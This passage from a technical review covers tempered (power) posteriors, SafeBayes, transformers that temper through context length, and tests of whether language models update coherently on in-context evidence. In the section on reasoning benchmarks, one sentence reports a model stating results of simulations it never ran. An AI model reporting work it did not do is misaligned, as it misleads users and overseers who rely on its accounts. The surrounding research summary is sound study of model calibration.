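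The right power depends on the true process, so a user has to estimate it from the data. In the regression experiment, choosing the power whose averaged forecasts have the lowest log loss gives a value close to 1, because this criterion favors the averaging that causes the problem. Treating the power as an unknown and fitting it by standard Bayesian methods failed for the same reason.

SafeBayes, an algorithm that Grünwald had proposed earlier, changes the order of two operations. Instead of averaging the hypotheses' forecasts and then taking the log loss, it takes each hypothesis's log loss and then averages:

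$$\hat\alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_\alpha(\cdot\mid x_{1:i-1})}\left[-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\right].$$

It works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of powers. The main experiment used $1, 2^{-1/3}, 2^{-2/3}$ and so on down to $2^{-8}$.
2. For each power, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Record the log loss that a hypothesis drawn at random from this posterior would have on the new observation, on average.
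4. Add up these losses and choose the power with the smallest total, or the largest such power if there is a tie.

The average loss of the hypotheses is never lower than the loss of their averaged forecast. In the coin example, suppose the next toss after three heads and a tail is heads. The averaged forecast of 13/17 has a loss of 0.387 bits, while the two hypotheses' losses average 0.440 bits under the ordinary posterior. The 0.053-bit difference measures how much the posterior still depends on mixing. It disappears once all the hypotheses with substantial weight agree about the next observation.

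If the model is correct, this difference should shrink quickly as data accumulate. When it stays large for a long time, SafeBayes reduces the power. Checking the posterior only once might not reveal the problem. With an exact tie, the posterior usually looks almost certain, but the total difference grows each time the posterior passes through even odds.

In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was correct. To reach a given squared error, it needed about twice as many observations with the wrong model as with the correct one, which is about what one would expect when half of the points are identical and carry little information. The proofs that SafeBayes converges require a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same observation. Gaussian regression doesn't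 meet this condition, so the evidence for SafeBayes there is experimental.

### What one power cannot correct

Tempering doesn't change which hypothesis is best in class, because multiplying every hypothesis's expected log loss by the same number leaves their order unchanged. If a coin has a bias of 0.7 and the only hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8, a tempered posterior still converges to 0.8, only more slowly. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, proved a version of this for smooth models with finitely many parameters. Raising the likelihood to the power $\alpha$ divides the posterior's limiting variance by $\alpha$, but in large samples the posterior mean behaves like the maximum-likelihood estimate whatever the power. Tempering therefore helps in the regression experiment, where the best-in-class hypothesis is good and ordinary updating is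 slow to find it, but it can't help much where the best hypothesis is poor.

A single power also rarely corrects every interval. Suppose a model estimates two means and assumes a variance of 1 for both measurements, but the true variances are 4 and 1/4. The first mean needs a power of 1/4 and the second a power of 4. Using 1/4 for both makes the second interval four times too wide. In the sandwich covariance notation, one power matches every variance and covariance only if $J$ is a multiple of $V$. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) states essentially this condition and proposes rescaling and shifting the posterior draws instead. In large samples, this method gives the same result for any initial power.

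The problem also appears in simulations. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tested a related posterior that replaces log loss with another loss, using a misspecified model of two interacting counts. In one setting with 500 observations, the 95% intervals covered the two individual parameters in 94.0% and 95.4% of repetitions but the interaction in only 88.8%. Coverage of the interaction was also generally the most sensitive to increases in the power.

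Other methods choose the power to match the information an experiment should provide, to imitate resampled data, or to target coverage directly, so they need not agree with SafeBayes or with one another. A recent proposal selects the power by checking whether data simulated from the posterior resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this fails even for a Gaussian linear model. If the variance is known, the check gives the same result for every power. If the variance is unknown and the prior is standard, the check's result, and therefore the choice of power, doesn't depend on the data.

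Tempering also makes the forecasts incoherent, even though the posterior is the same whether the data are processed in two batches or all together. With the 0.2 and 0.8 coins and a power of 1/2, the forecast after three heads and a tail is 0.68. Another head would raise it to 0.733 and a tail would lower it to 0.6. Weighted by the forecast's own probabilities, these average to 0.691 rather than 0.68, which violates the martingale property. A network that tempered its evidence would therefore fail a martingale check even if tempering made its uncertainty more accurate.

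### Tempering through context length

Some transformers temper the evidence without being trained to. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) derived this in *Universal priors* for transformers that estimate many unknown rates at once. For example, an insurer might know how many claims each of 512 drivers made last year and want to estimate each driver's underlying claim rate. Each count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and the drivers' rates come from an unknown distribution. The other drivers' counts are informative because if nearly all of them are low, a driver with three claims has probably been unlucky.

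To train the transformer, the researchers repeatedly generate a random distribution of rates, draw rates from it and draw a count for each rate. The transformer learns to estimate the rates from all the counts by minimizing squared error, so its ideal output is the posterior mean under the training prior.

The transformer has no positional encoding to mark where each count stands in the sequence, and each count can attend to all the others. Its attention layers take weighted averages, so the estimate for one driver depends only on that driver's count and the proportion of each count in the context. Repeating the context four times would therefore leave every estimate unchanged.

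Let $\mu(x)$ be the proportion of drivers with $x$ claims, and let $G$ be a possible distribution of rates, which gives a count $x$ the probability $f_G(x)$. For a context of the training length $n$, the log-likelihood of $G$ is

$$n\sum_x\mu(x)\log f_G(x).$$

A transformer that has learned the exact answer at this length has in effect learned to use this formula, with $n$ fixed. Given a longer context of $n_{\text{test}}$ counts, it applies the same formula to the new proportions. Since $\mu(x)$ is now the number of drivers with $x$ claims divided by $n_{\text{test}}$, the formula becomes

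$$\frac{n}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}}\log f_G(x_i).$$

When a transformer trained on $n$ counts is given $n_{\text{test}}$, the log-likelihood of the whole context is multiplied by $n/n_{\text{test}}$, so the transformer uses a tempered posterior with $\alpha=n/n_{\text{test}}$. A transformer trained on 512 counts and given 2,048 would use a power of 1/4.

Cannella and colleagues checked this on problems where they could compute the tempered posterior exactly. They trained transformers on only two, five or ten fixed distributions of rates, gave them contexts of several lengths, and compared their estimates with those of posteriors tempered by many powers. With two training distributions, the transformer's estimates were extremely close to the tempered ones for every pair of lengths, and the best-fitting power was about $n/n_{\text{test}}$. The same held for five and ten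 distributions, with more variation between runs. This is good evidence that the transformers temper in the predicted way, because we would not expect an unrelated error to follow the ratio of the two lengths.

The theory also predicts that a longer context will eventually stop helping. When the test context length $n_{\text{test}}$ exceeds the training length $n$, all the counts together carry only the weight of $n$ ordinary ones, so the prior's influence never falls below its level at the training length. For example, a network that learned the uniform-prior forecast for a coin at 512 tosses and had access only to the frequency of heads $f$ would forecast $(512f+1)/514$ for any number of tosses. More tosses would make the frequency more accurate but would not weaken the pull toward one half. For the Poisson problem, Cannella and colleagues bound the excess squared error by roughly $1/n$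 instead of $1/n_{\text{test}}$. In their experiments with transformers trained on 512 counts, the excess error kept falling on longer contexts but could then level off.

The theorem doesn't establish that long contexts protect such transformers against misspecification, which is an inference from the general theory of tempering. Its guarantee assumes that the counts are Poisson, that the rates stay below a known maximum, and that the training prior gives enough probability to the neighborhood of every possible distribution of rates. Under these assumptions, the prior always covers the true process. The transformers output single estimates, so the experiments provide no evidence about their intervals.

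Even if the inference is right, the amount of tempering would depend on the length of the context and not on how wrong the model is. Suppose a network of this kind learned the posterior for the wrong-variance model from contexts of 100 measurements. Its posterior for the mean would keep a standard deviation of 0.1 on any longer context. The actual standard deviation of the sample mean is 0.2 with 100 measurements, 0.1 with 400 and 0.05 with 1,600. The network would therefore be overconfident until the context reached 400 measurements, where its uncertainty would be correct, and increasingly underconfident after that. The same algebra gives a tempering power above 1 on contexts shorter than those in training, although the theorem covers only longer ones.

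The result also requires a fixed training length. If lengths vary in training, a good forecast depends on the number of observations, which this architecture can't recover from proportions alone. For the same reason, one of Müller and colleagues' PFNs gave the same forecast after one head as after ten. Most language models use positional information and read text in one direction, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

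### Networks that take the power as an input

A user can also deliberately train a network to temper. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, trained a single network that takes a dataset and a power and outputs the corresponding tempered posterior. Earlier methods needed a new round of sampling for every dataset and every power.

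A network trained on ordinary simulations learns only the posterior for a power of $\alpha=1$, because the simulator produces parameters and data with joint probability $p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)$. Sun and colleagues train networks for other powers in two ways. The first reuses ordinary simulations but weights each one by $p(x\mid\theta)^{\alpha-1}$ in the training loss. Multiplying the joint probability by this weight gives $p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)^\alpha$, so the network learns the tempered posterior. The simulator's likelihood is usually unavailable, so another network has to estimate it. When $\alpha$ is below 1, simulations whose data were unlikely given their parameters get larger weights, and as $\alpha$ falls, a few simulations can dominate the loss.

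The second method creates new training pairs. A network learns the direction in which the joint probability of parameters and data increases most steeply, and a short random walk uses these directions to move simulated pairs toward the tempered distribution. This can produce datasets that the simulator would hardly ever generate, which might help when real data differ from simulated data. But errors in the learned directions carry over to the training pairs.

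On four standard benchmarks, the networks' posteriors were broadly comparable to those from slower samplers run separately for each power. Reweighting worked well near a power of 1 but became less accurate at small powers, where the random walk was more accurate on two of the benchmarks. The random walk had difficulty when the posterior had separate groups of plausible values.

Sun and colleagues also applied reweighting to real recordings from nerve cells, which their simulator is known to describe imperfectly. They compared posteriors for eight parameters at powers of 0.1, 1 and 2. Most changed little, and voltage curves simulated from the posterior at 0.1 reproduced the main spike timing in three selected recordings. The researchers interpreted the small changes as stability. But if the data determined the parameters well, raising the power from 0.1 to 2 should make the posteriors about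 4.5 times narrower. The recordings may contain little information about most of these parameters, or the network may respond too weakly to the power. Nobody knows the cells' true parameters, so the comparison can't show whether any of the powers gives accurate intervals.

Tempering the target also does not correct a network's drift on unfamiliar data. Sun and colleagues warn that their networks may become less accurate on unusual datasets. They add that reweighting offers only limited protection against severe misspecification, because it cannot add parameter values or data that the simulations did not cover.

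## Do large language models update coherently on evidence in their context?

When a transformer has trained only on coin flips or regression tasks, researchers can write down its training prior and compute the exact Bayesian forecast. They can't do this for a large language model, because nobody can list the processes that produced its training text or say how probable each one was. For the same reason, they can't be certain that a process lies outside the model class. Even a coin that behaves oddly may resemble something in the training text.

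Researchers can still test coherence, because this only requires comparing a model's forecasts with one another. The best-known test uses the martingale property introduced earlier, which requires the expected next forecast to equal the current one.

### A test that needs no prior

The property holds whenever a predictor treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability. Let $f_n$ be the predictor's forecast for heads after $n$ tosses, and let $P(HT)$ be the probability it gives to a head and then a tail on the next two tosses. Averaging over the next toss with the predictor's own probabilities gives

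$$\mathbb{E}[f_{n+1}]=P(HH)+P(TH)=P(HH)+P(HT)=f_n.$$

The first sum covers the two ways the second new toss can be a head. Because the tosses are exchangeable, we can replace $P(TH)$ with $P(HT)$, which gives the probability that the first new toss is a head.

Suppose a predictor forecasts heads with probability 0.5, and would update to 0.8 after a head or 0.4 after a tail. The expected next forecast is 0.6 rather than 0.5, which violates the property. These forecasts give "head, tail" a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and "tail, head" a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But a coin with bias $\theta$ gives both sequences the probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, so they are equally likely under any prior on $\theta$, and no such prior could have produced these forecasts.

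By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor treats an endless sequence as exchangeable exactly when its forecasts follow from Bayes' rule with some prior over hypotheses that make the observations independent. A violation of exchangeability rules out all such priors, but not priors under which order matters. For example, a Bayesian who thinks a coin's bias tends to drift back toward one half would violate exchangeability. Falck and colleagues therefore focus on cases where the order is known to be irrelevant, such as the order of patients in a randomized trial.

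The new data in the test must also come from the predictor's own forecasts. For example, an exact Bayesian might give equal probability to coin biases of 0.2 and 0.8 when every real coin has a bias of 0.8. The first forecast is 0.5, and the average forecast after one real toss is 0.61. This predictable rise comes from a poor prior, even though the updating is coherent.

### Coherence and accuracy

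Exact updating is coherent even on the alternating machine, which its model class leaves out. An incoherent predictor can also forecast well. Suppose someone computes the exact forecasts for a uniform prior over a coin's bias and rounds each one to the nearest tenth. After three heads and a tail, the forecast is 0.7 instead of 0.667. Another head would leave it at 0.7 and a tail would lower it to 0.6, so the expected next forecast is 0.67. The check fails because this differs from the current forecast of 0.7. But if the exact forecast is right, rounding it adds less than 0.003 nats to the expected log loss. Neither passing nor failing the check is therefore evidence about whether the model class is right.

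Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose measuring how much order sensitivity adds to log loss instead of treating it as a refutation of Bayesian accounts. They show that the expected regret of using a single order equals the regret of the forecast averaged over orders, plus the amount by which averaging reduces regret. For example, suppose the exact forecast is 0.7 and a model forecasts 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the order of the same tosses. Its average regret is 0.025 nats. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.7, which removes all of that regret.

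### The first martingale tests

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all of which are now at least three years old. They gave each model a dataset, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether the average changed as the continuations grew longer. They compared the changes with the sampling variation of an exact Bayesian predictor.

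With 50 coin tosses in the context, most models passed when the continuations were 25 tosses long. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more common when the continuations were 100 tosses long, but these failures are weaker evidence because small errors accumulate when a model predicts from its own output. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each toss, it would make at least one error in 22% of the 25-toss continuations and 63% of the 100-toss continuations.

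The models did worse on numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With 100 numbers in the context and continuations of 50, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. But GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

The spread of a model's continuations shows how uncertain it is about the coin's bias, and this spread should shrink as the context grows. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. Tempering with a fixed power would change the size of the spread but not the rate at which it shrinks, so tempering can't explain the slower shrinkage. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses.

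### How quickly coin tosses correct a biased start

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. They tested small open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Before seeing any tosses, every model favored heads. Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, usually gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the prompt said that the coin always or never landed heads.

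Actual tosses in the prompt worked better than statements. Three improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. But a prior has to be strong to matter after 100 tosses. For a coin with a bias of 0.2, a starting forecast of 0.7 with the weight of two tosses would by then leave an error of only 0.01.

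Another of their experiments suggests that the models also discount older evidence. The coin's bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 tosses, and the researchers fitted a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier tosses by a factor $\gamma$ at each new toss. Ordinary updating has $\gamma=1$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the total weight of past tosses cannot exceed that of $1/(1-\gamma)$ tosses. The last column shows this limit.

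| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Most tosses the context can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Such forgetting helps when the coin changes. At the end of this sequence, a Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin would forecast about 0.5, twice the true bias. But if the coin had a fixed bias of 0.75, forgetting with Llama-3.1-8B's value of $\gamma$ would keep the forecasts varying with a standard deviation of about 0.11, however long the context. The forecasts would then be inconsistent for the true bias, even though a fixed coin is an ordinary process. However, $\gamma$ was fitted to forecasts for a coin that did change, and the models may forget less when nothing changes.

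The martingale test can't detect this kind of forgetting. If the weighted numbers of heads and tails are $a$ and $b$, the forecast is $p=a/(a+b)$, and the expected next forecast is

$$\frac{\gamma a+p}{\gamma(a+b)+1}=p.$$

The rule passes even though reordering the same tosses changes its forecasts. Passing is therefore not sufficient for coherence on exchangeable data, though it is necessary.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tracked the predictions of seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models over 100 coin tosses. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' often moved too far toward 0 or 1. Part of that overshoot may come from the prompt, which asked the models to predict the next toss. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering "heads" gives the most correct guesses on average. A model that gives "heads" a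 probability near 1 may therefore be making the best guess without being overconfident about the coin.

### Larger models and the size of their updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, test updating on ordinary sentences by taking both the prior and the likelihood from the model itself. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favorite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers social observers. The researchers measure:

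1. how probable the model makes each author before the evidence;
2. how probable it makes the evidence if the text has already named the author;
3. how probable it makes each author after the evidence.

The second measurement gives a log-likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, this ratio should equal the change in log-odds from the first measurement to the third. Imran and colleagues call the correlation between the ratio and the actual change, over 6,460 cases, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The table also gives the slope of the actual change against the ratio, which would be 1 under exact Bayesian updating.

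| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of six capability benchmarks. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model whose updates were always half as large as Bayes' rule requires would score 1, and all the tested models updated too little.

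We would expect low slopes from tempering with a power of about 0.3 to 0.5, but noise in the expected updates could also cause them, because it flattens a fitted line. Imran and colleagues also found lower slopes when the evidence text was less probable, which a single fixed power would not explain. Their models had no instruction tuning and at most about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to current systems.

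### The same evidence in two forms

A forecast alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. With a uniform prior, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss. Another head raises the first forecast to 0.6 but the second only to 0.512.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model 64 coin tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, and then added 16 new tosses. They asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss is heads. From the change in the model's estimate, they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. For an exact Bayesian, the result would be 64 in every case.

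| Model | Next 100: record | Next 100: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

No single prior over coins could produce most of these rows, because the record and the summary contain the same evidence and the two questions have the same answer. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest, although Imran's trend might suggest that larger models would do better.

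Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of past evidence and instead re-estimate the count from the text each time. In Llama-3.1-8B, they blocked positions after the 64 tosses from attending to the first 48. The weight of the record fell to 29% of its original value, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view.

Writing the counts down largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts and added the new ones. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether the model saw them as a summary or as a record. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

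Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar benefit from reasoning on a harder task. They generated worlds of fictional proteins and stated the prior and relevant distributions in the prompt, so an exact posterior existed even though the model's training prior was unknown. Without reasoning, the models soon diverged from the exact posterior. After six experiments, they gave the correct protein class an average probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian who chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact posterior. In a version with no closed-form answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only when it could run code. Without code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run.

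These successes show that the models can apply Bayes' rule when someone states the hypotheses. This ability does not correct for a wrong model class. If the prompt had described the proteins incorrectly, a model that calculated perfectly would have made the same errors as exact Bayesian updating from that description.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Someone who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, would pay 1.1 for bets that return exactly 1. This guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. The researchers found Dutch books in over half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of error when they asked related questions in separate chats. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A model can therefore be nearly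 coherent within one context but not across contexts.

### Belief drift

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times, with each answer visible to the next. The model's own answers add no outside information, so its average forecast should stay the same. Instead, it drifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off.

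Putting a few answers from ordinary, separate queries into the prompt as seeds reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early forecasts match the average of its later ones. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
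| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 | 3.04 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| Repeated answers, 1 seed | 74% | 0.152 | 0.91 |
| Repeated answers, 5 seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned, 5 seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

Without seeds, accuracy was far lower than with a direct answer, so a forecast can stop drifting and still be inaccurate. Adding seeds reduced the drift and the log loss but increased the calibration error. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that coherence does not guarantee calibration.

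Reasoning can also cause drift. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had models reason about forecasting questions, debates over values and the acceptance of academic papers. Another model rated how strongly each step supported a conclusion. The score is the slope of the change in belief against the starting belief, and this slope should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A slope of 0.1, about the average for the debates over values, means that a belief starting at 0.9 rises by 0.08 more per step than one starting at 0.1.

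Random errors in the ratings probably don't explain this result. If the rater put a starting belief too high by chance, an apparent fall would usually follow, which would push the score below zero. On forecasting questions, set-ups with larger violations also had less accurate forecasts, but this correlation doesn't show that removing the drift would improve the forecasts. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The results don't contradict the success of reasoning on coin flips, because counting heads gives a model the quantity it needs, whereas a model reasoning about an open question may only repeat its first opinion.

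### Calibration as examples accumulate

If a language model updated exactly by Bayes' rule and its prior matched the tasks people gave it, its forecasts would be calibrated on average at every context length. More examples would make it more accurate, and its confidence would rise to match its accuracy.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, found that accuracy usually rose with more labeled examples, but calibration error changed erratically. On a task about when to call a software tool, calibration error rose while accuracy stayed about the same. The average calibration error over eight tasks was 12.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen examples, and 18.3 for the much smaller Phi-4-mini with examples chosen for their similarity to the test input.

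Instruction tuning may contribute to incoherent updating. Falck and colleagues suggested it as a reason why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coins. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, whatever the chat format, but poor calibration is not direct evidence of incoherence.

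Models also differ in how much they update on the same evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured this with up to 16 pieces of scientific evidence per question. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning and by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Starting from even odds, that would give probabilities of 73% and 58%. Qwen3's larger update could come from using the evidence better or from overreacting to it.

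Calibration error on real tasks is similarly hard to trace to a cause, because a wrong model class, a poor prior, or incoherent updating can each produce it. The choice of examples can add to the error, since examples picked for their similarity to the test input are not a random sample of the task. Even a coherent Bayesian who treated them as a random sample would be updating with a wrong model.

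## Which changes to training or inference reduce the errors?

A forecast can be bad because the model class lacks the true process, because the prior gives that process too little probability, or because the network departs from exact updating on unfamiliar data. Fixing one cause can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For instance, tempering can correct the width of a posterior but can't improve the predictions of the best hypothesis in the class if they are poor.

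### Training on a wider prior

The obvious way to fix a missing hypothesis is to add it to the training data. Nobody can list every process a network might be given, but for some problems a very simple prior is wide enough. Cannella and colleagues prove this for the transformers described earlier that estimate many rates at once, such as drivers' claim rates from last year's claims. They call a training prior universal if, for every distribution of rates up to a known maximum $A$, exact updating with enough counts becomes as accurate as an estimator that is given the true distribution.

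One universal prior for contexts of $n$ counts works as follows:

1. Draw $k$ rates uniformly between 0 and $A$, where $k$ is a constant times $\log n/\log\log n$.
2. Draw $k$ weights that sum to one, with every combination equally likely.
3. Give each driver one of the $k$ rates, chosen with these weights, and draw a Poisson count from it.

Such a small number of rates is enough because Poisson noise blurs the differences between rate distributions. For any smooth distribution of rates, some mixture of a few rates produces almost the same counts. The prior gives the neighborhood of such a mixture a probability of at least $e^{-E}$, where $E$ grows like $\log^2 n/\log\log n$. By the earlier bound on total log loss, this adds at most about $E$ nats of loss over the whole context, or $E/n$ per count, which goes to zero. The excess squared error is at most a constant times $\log^3 n/\big(n(\log\log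 n)^2\big)$. No method can improve on this worst case by more than a factor of about $\log n$.

In the experiments, the prior used 10 rates between 0 and 50, and each context had 512 counts. The transformer did better than a strong classical method, maximum-likelihood fitting of the distribution of rates, on two families of test distributions that differed from the training distribution. But the theorem is about exact updating. The amount of training data that guarantees a good approximation grows faster than any power of $n$, though less may be enough.

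A universal prior covers every distribution of rates, but it doesn't correct a wrong likelihood, because it still assumes Poisson counts. Suppose every driver has a long-run rate of one claim a year, but each driver's luck with weather and traffic multiplies that rate for the year by a random factor drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The network would correctly infer the distribution of this year's rates, and it would estimate $(x+1)/2$ for a driver with $x$ claims. A driver with three claims would get an estimate of 2, twice the long-run rate, no matter how many other drivers are in the context.

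### When the right process is in the prior but rare

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound the harm when tasks in use follow a distribution $\mu$ instead of the training prior $\pi$. They measure the distance between the two by the chi-squared divergence, which for a list of possible tasks $\theta$ satisfies

$$\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1=\sum_\theta\frac{\mu(\theta)^2}{\pi(\theta)}.$$

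If the quantity to predict has an expected value between $-R$ and $R$, the network's excess squared error in use is at most

$$4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\big)\,\varepsilon}+2B.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how much worse the network does than exact updating on the training distribution, and $B$ is the error of exact updating on the tasks in use. If a user has only 0.8 coins, and those coins made up one training sequence in a thousand, $\chi^2+1$ is 1,000. To keep the first term as small as it was without the shift, $\varepsilon$ would have to be a thousand times smaller. For a coin outside the class, the divergence is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

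Ma and colleagues apply this to regression functions of varying smoothness. They prove that a large enough transformer with enough training adapts to the smoothness of each new function. The shift also doesn't slow the rate at which its error falls with more examples, and even a method that knew $\mu$ could not achieve a faster rate. In their simulations, training functions had random coefficients between −1 and 1, and restricting the test coefficients to between 0 and 1 barely changed the error. The divergence in this kind of test can be very large, because $\chi^2+1$ doubles with every coefficient whose range is halved. The bound is therefore probably much too pessimistic here.

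These results concern the transport term in the error decomposition, which is the change in loss when familiar tasks appear in new proportions. They do not apply to tasks that the prior excludes.

### What a wide prior costs

Feder and Urbanke tested their two coin transformers on the same sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 tosses, the transformer trained on only those two biases had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the one trained on all biases. The corresponding difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so narrowing the training biases reduced the transformer's loss by almost exactly as much as narrowing the prior reduced the Bayesian predictor's.

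That loss is small compared with the loss from leaving out the right coin. On a coin with a bias of 0.4, exact updating with the narrow prior loses about 37 bits more over 256 tosses than exact updating with the wide one. The wide prior is therefore better on average if more than about 6% of the coins have a bias of 0.4 and the rest have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Shorter sequences make the narrow prior more favorable, because the losses from a wrong class accumulate over fewer tosses.

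In larger problems, the shape of the prior matters as well as its range. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study priors whose tails fall off at different speeds. For exact updating on a true task $\theta^*$, they bound the posterior's average divergence from that task after $T$ observations by a constant times

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

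plus a term of order $\log T/T$ that hardly depends on the prior. The next table compares $\log 1/\pi(\theta^*)$ for two priors with the same variance, a normal distribution and a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails.

| Distance of the task from the center, in standard deviations | Normal prior (nats) | Student's t prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
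| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The heavy-tailed prior is slightly worse for moderately unusual tasks and far better for extreme ones. But it makes training harder, because rare extreme tasks strongly influence the loss and a finite training set represents them poorly. Azizian and Hasan prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss that gets worse as the tails get heavier. They connect this with the task-diversity threshold, since a transformer needs enough training tasks to learn the prior itself instead of memorizing the tasks drawn from it.

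Their experiments agree with both sides of the trade-off. With unlimited training tasks in linear regression, the normal prior did best when test tasks were close to the training center, and heavy-tailed priors did best when they were far away. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Dependence within a sequence raised the number of tasks needed. Cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for a random process with a long memory but made almost no difference for one with a shorter memory. Heavy tails speed up learning far from the center because they give distant tasks more probability. Where a prior is exactly zero, the error does not vanish, however long the context.

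### Inferring the prior from related tasks

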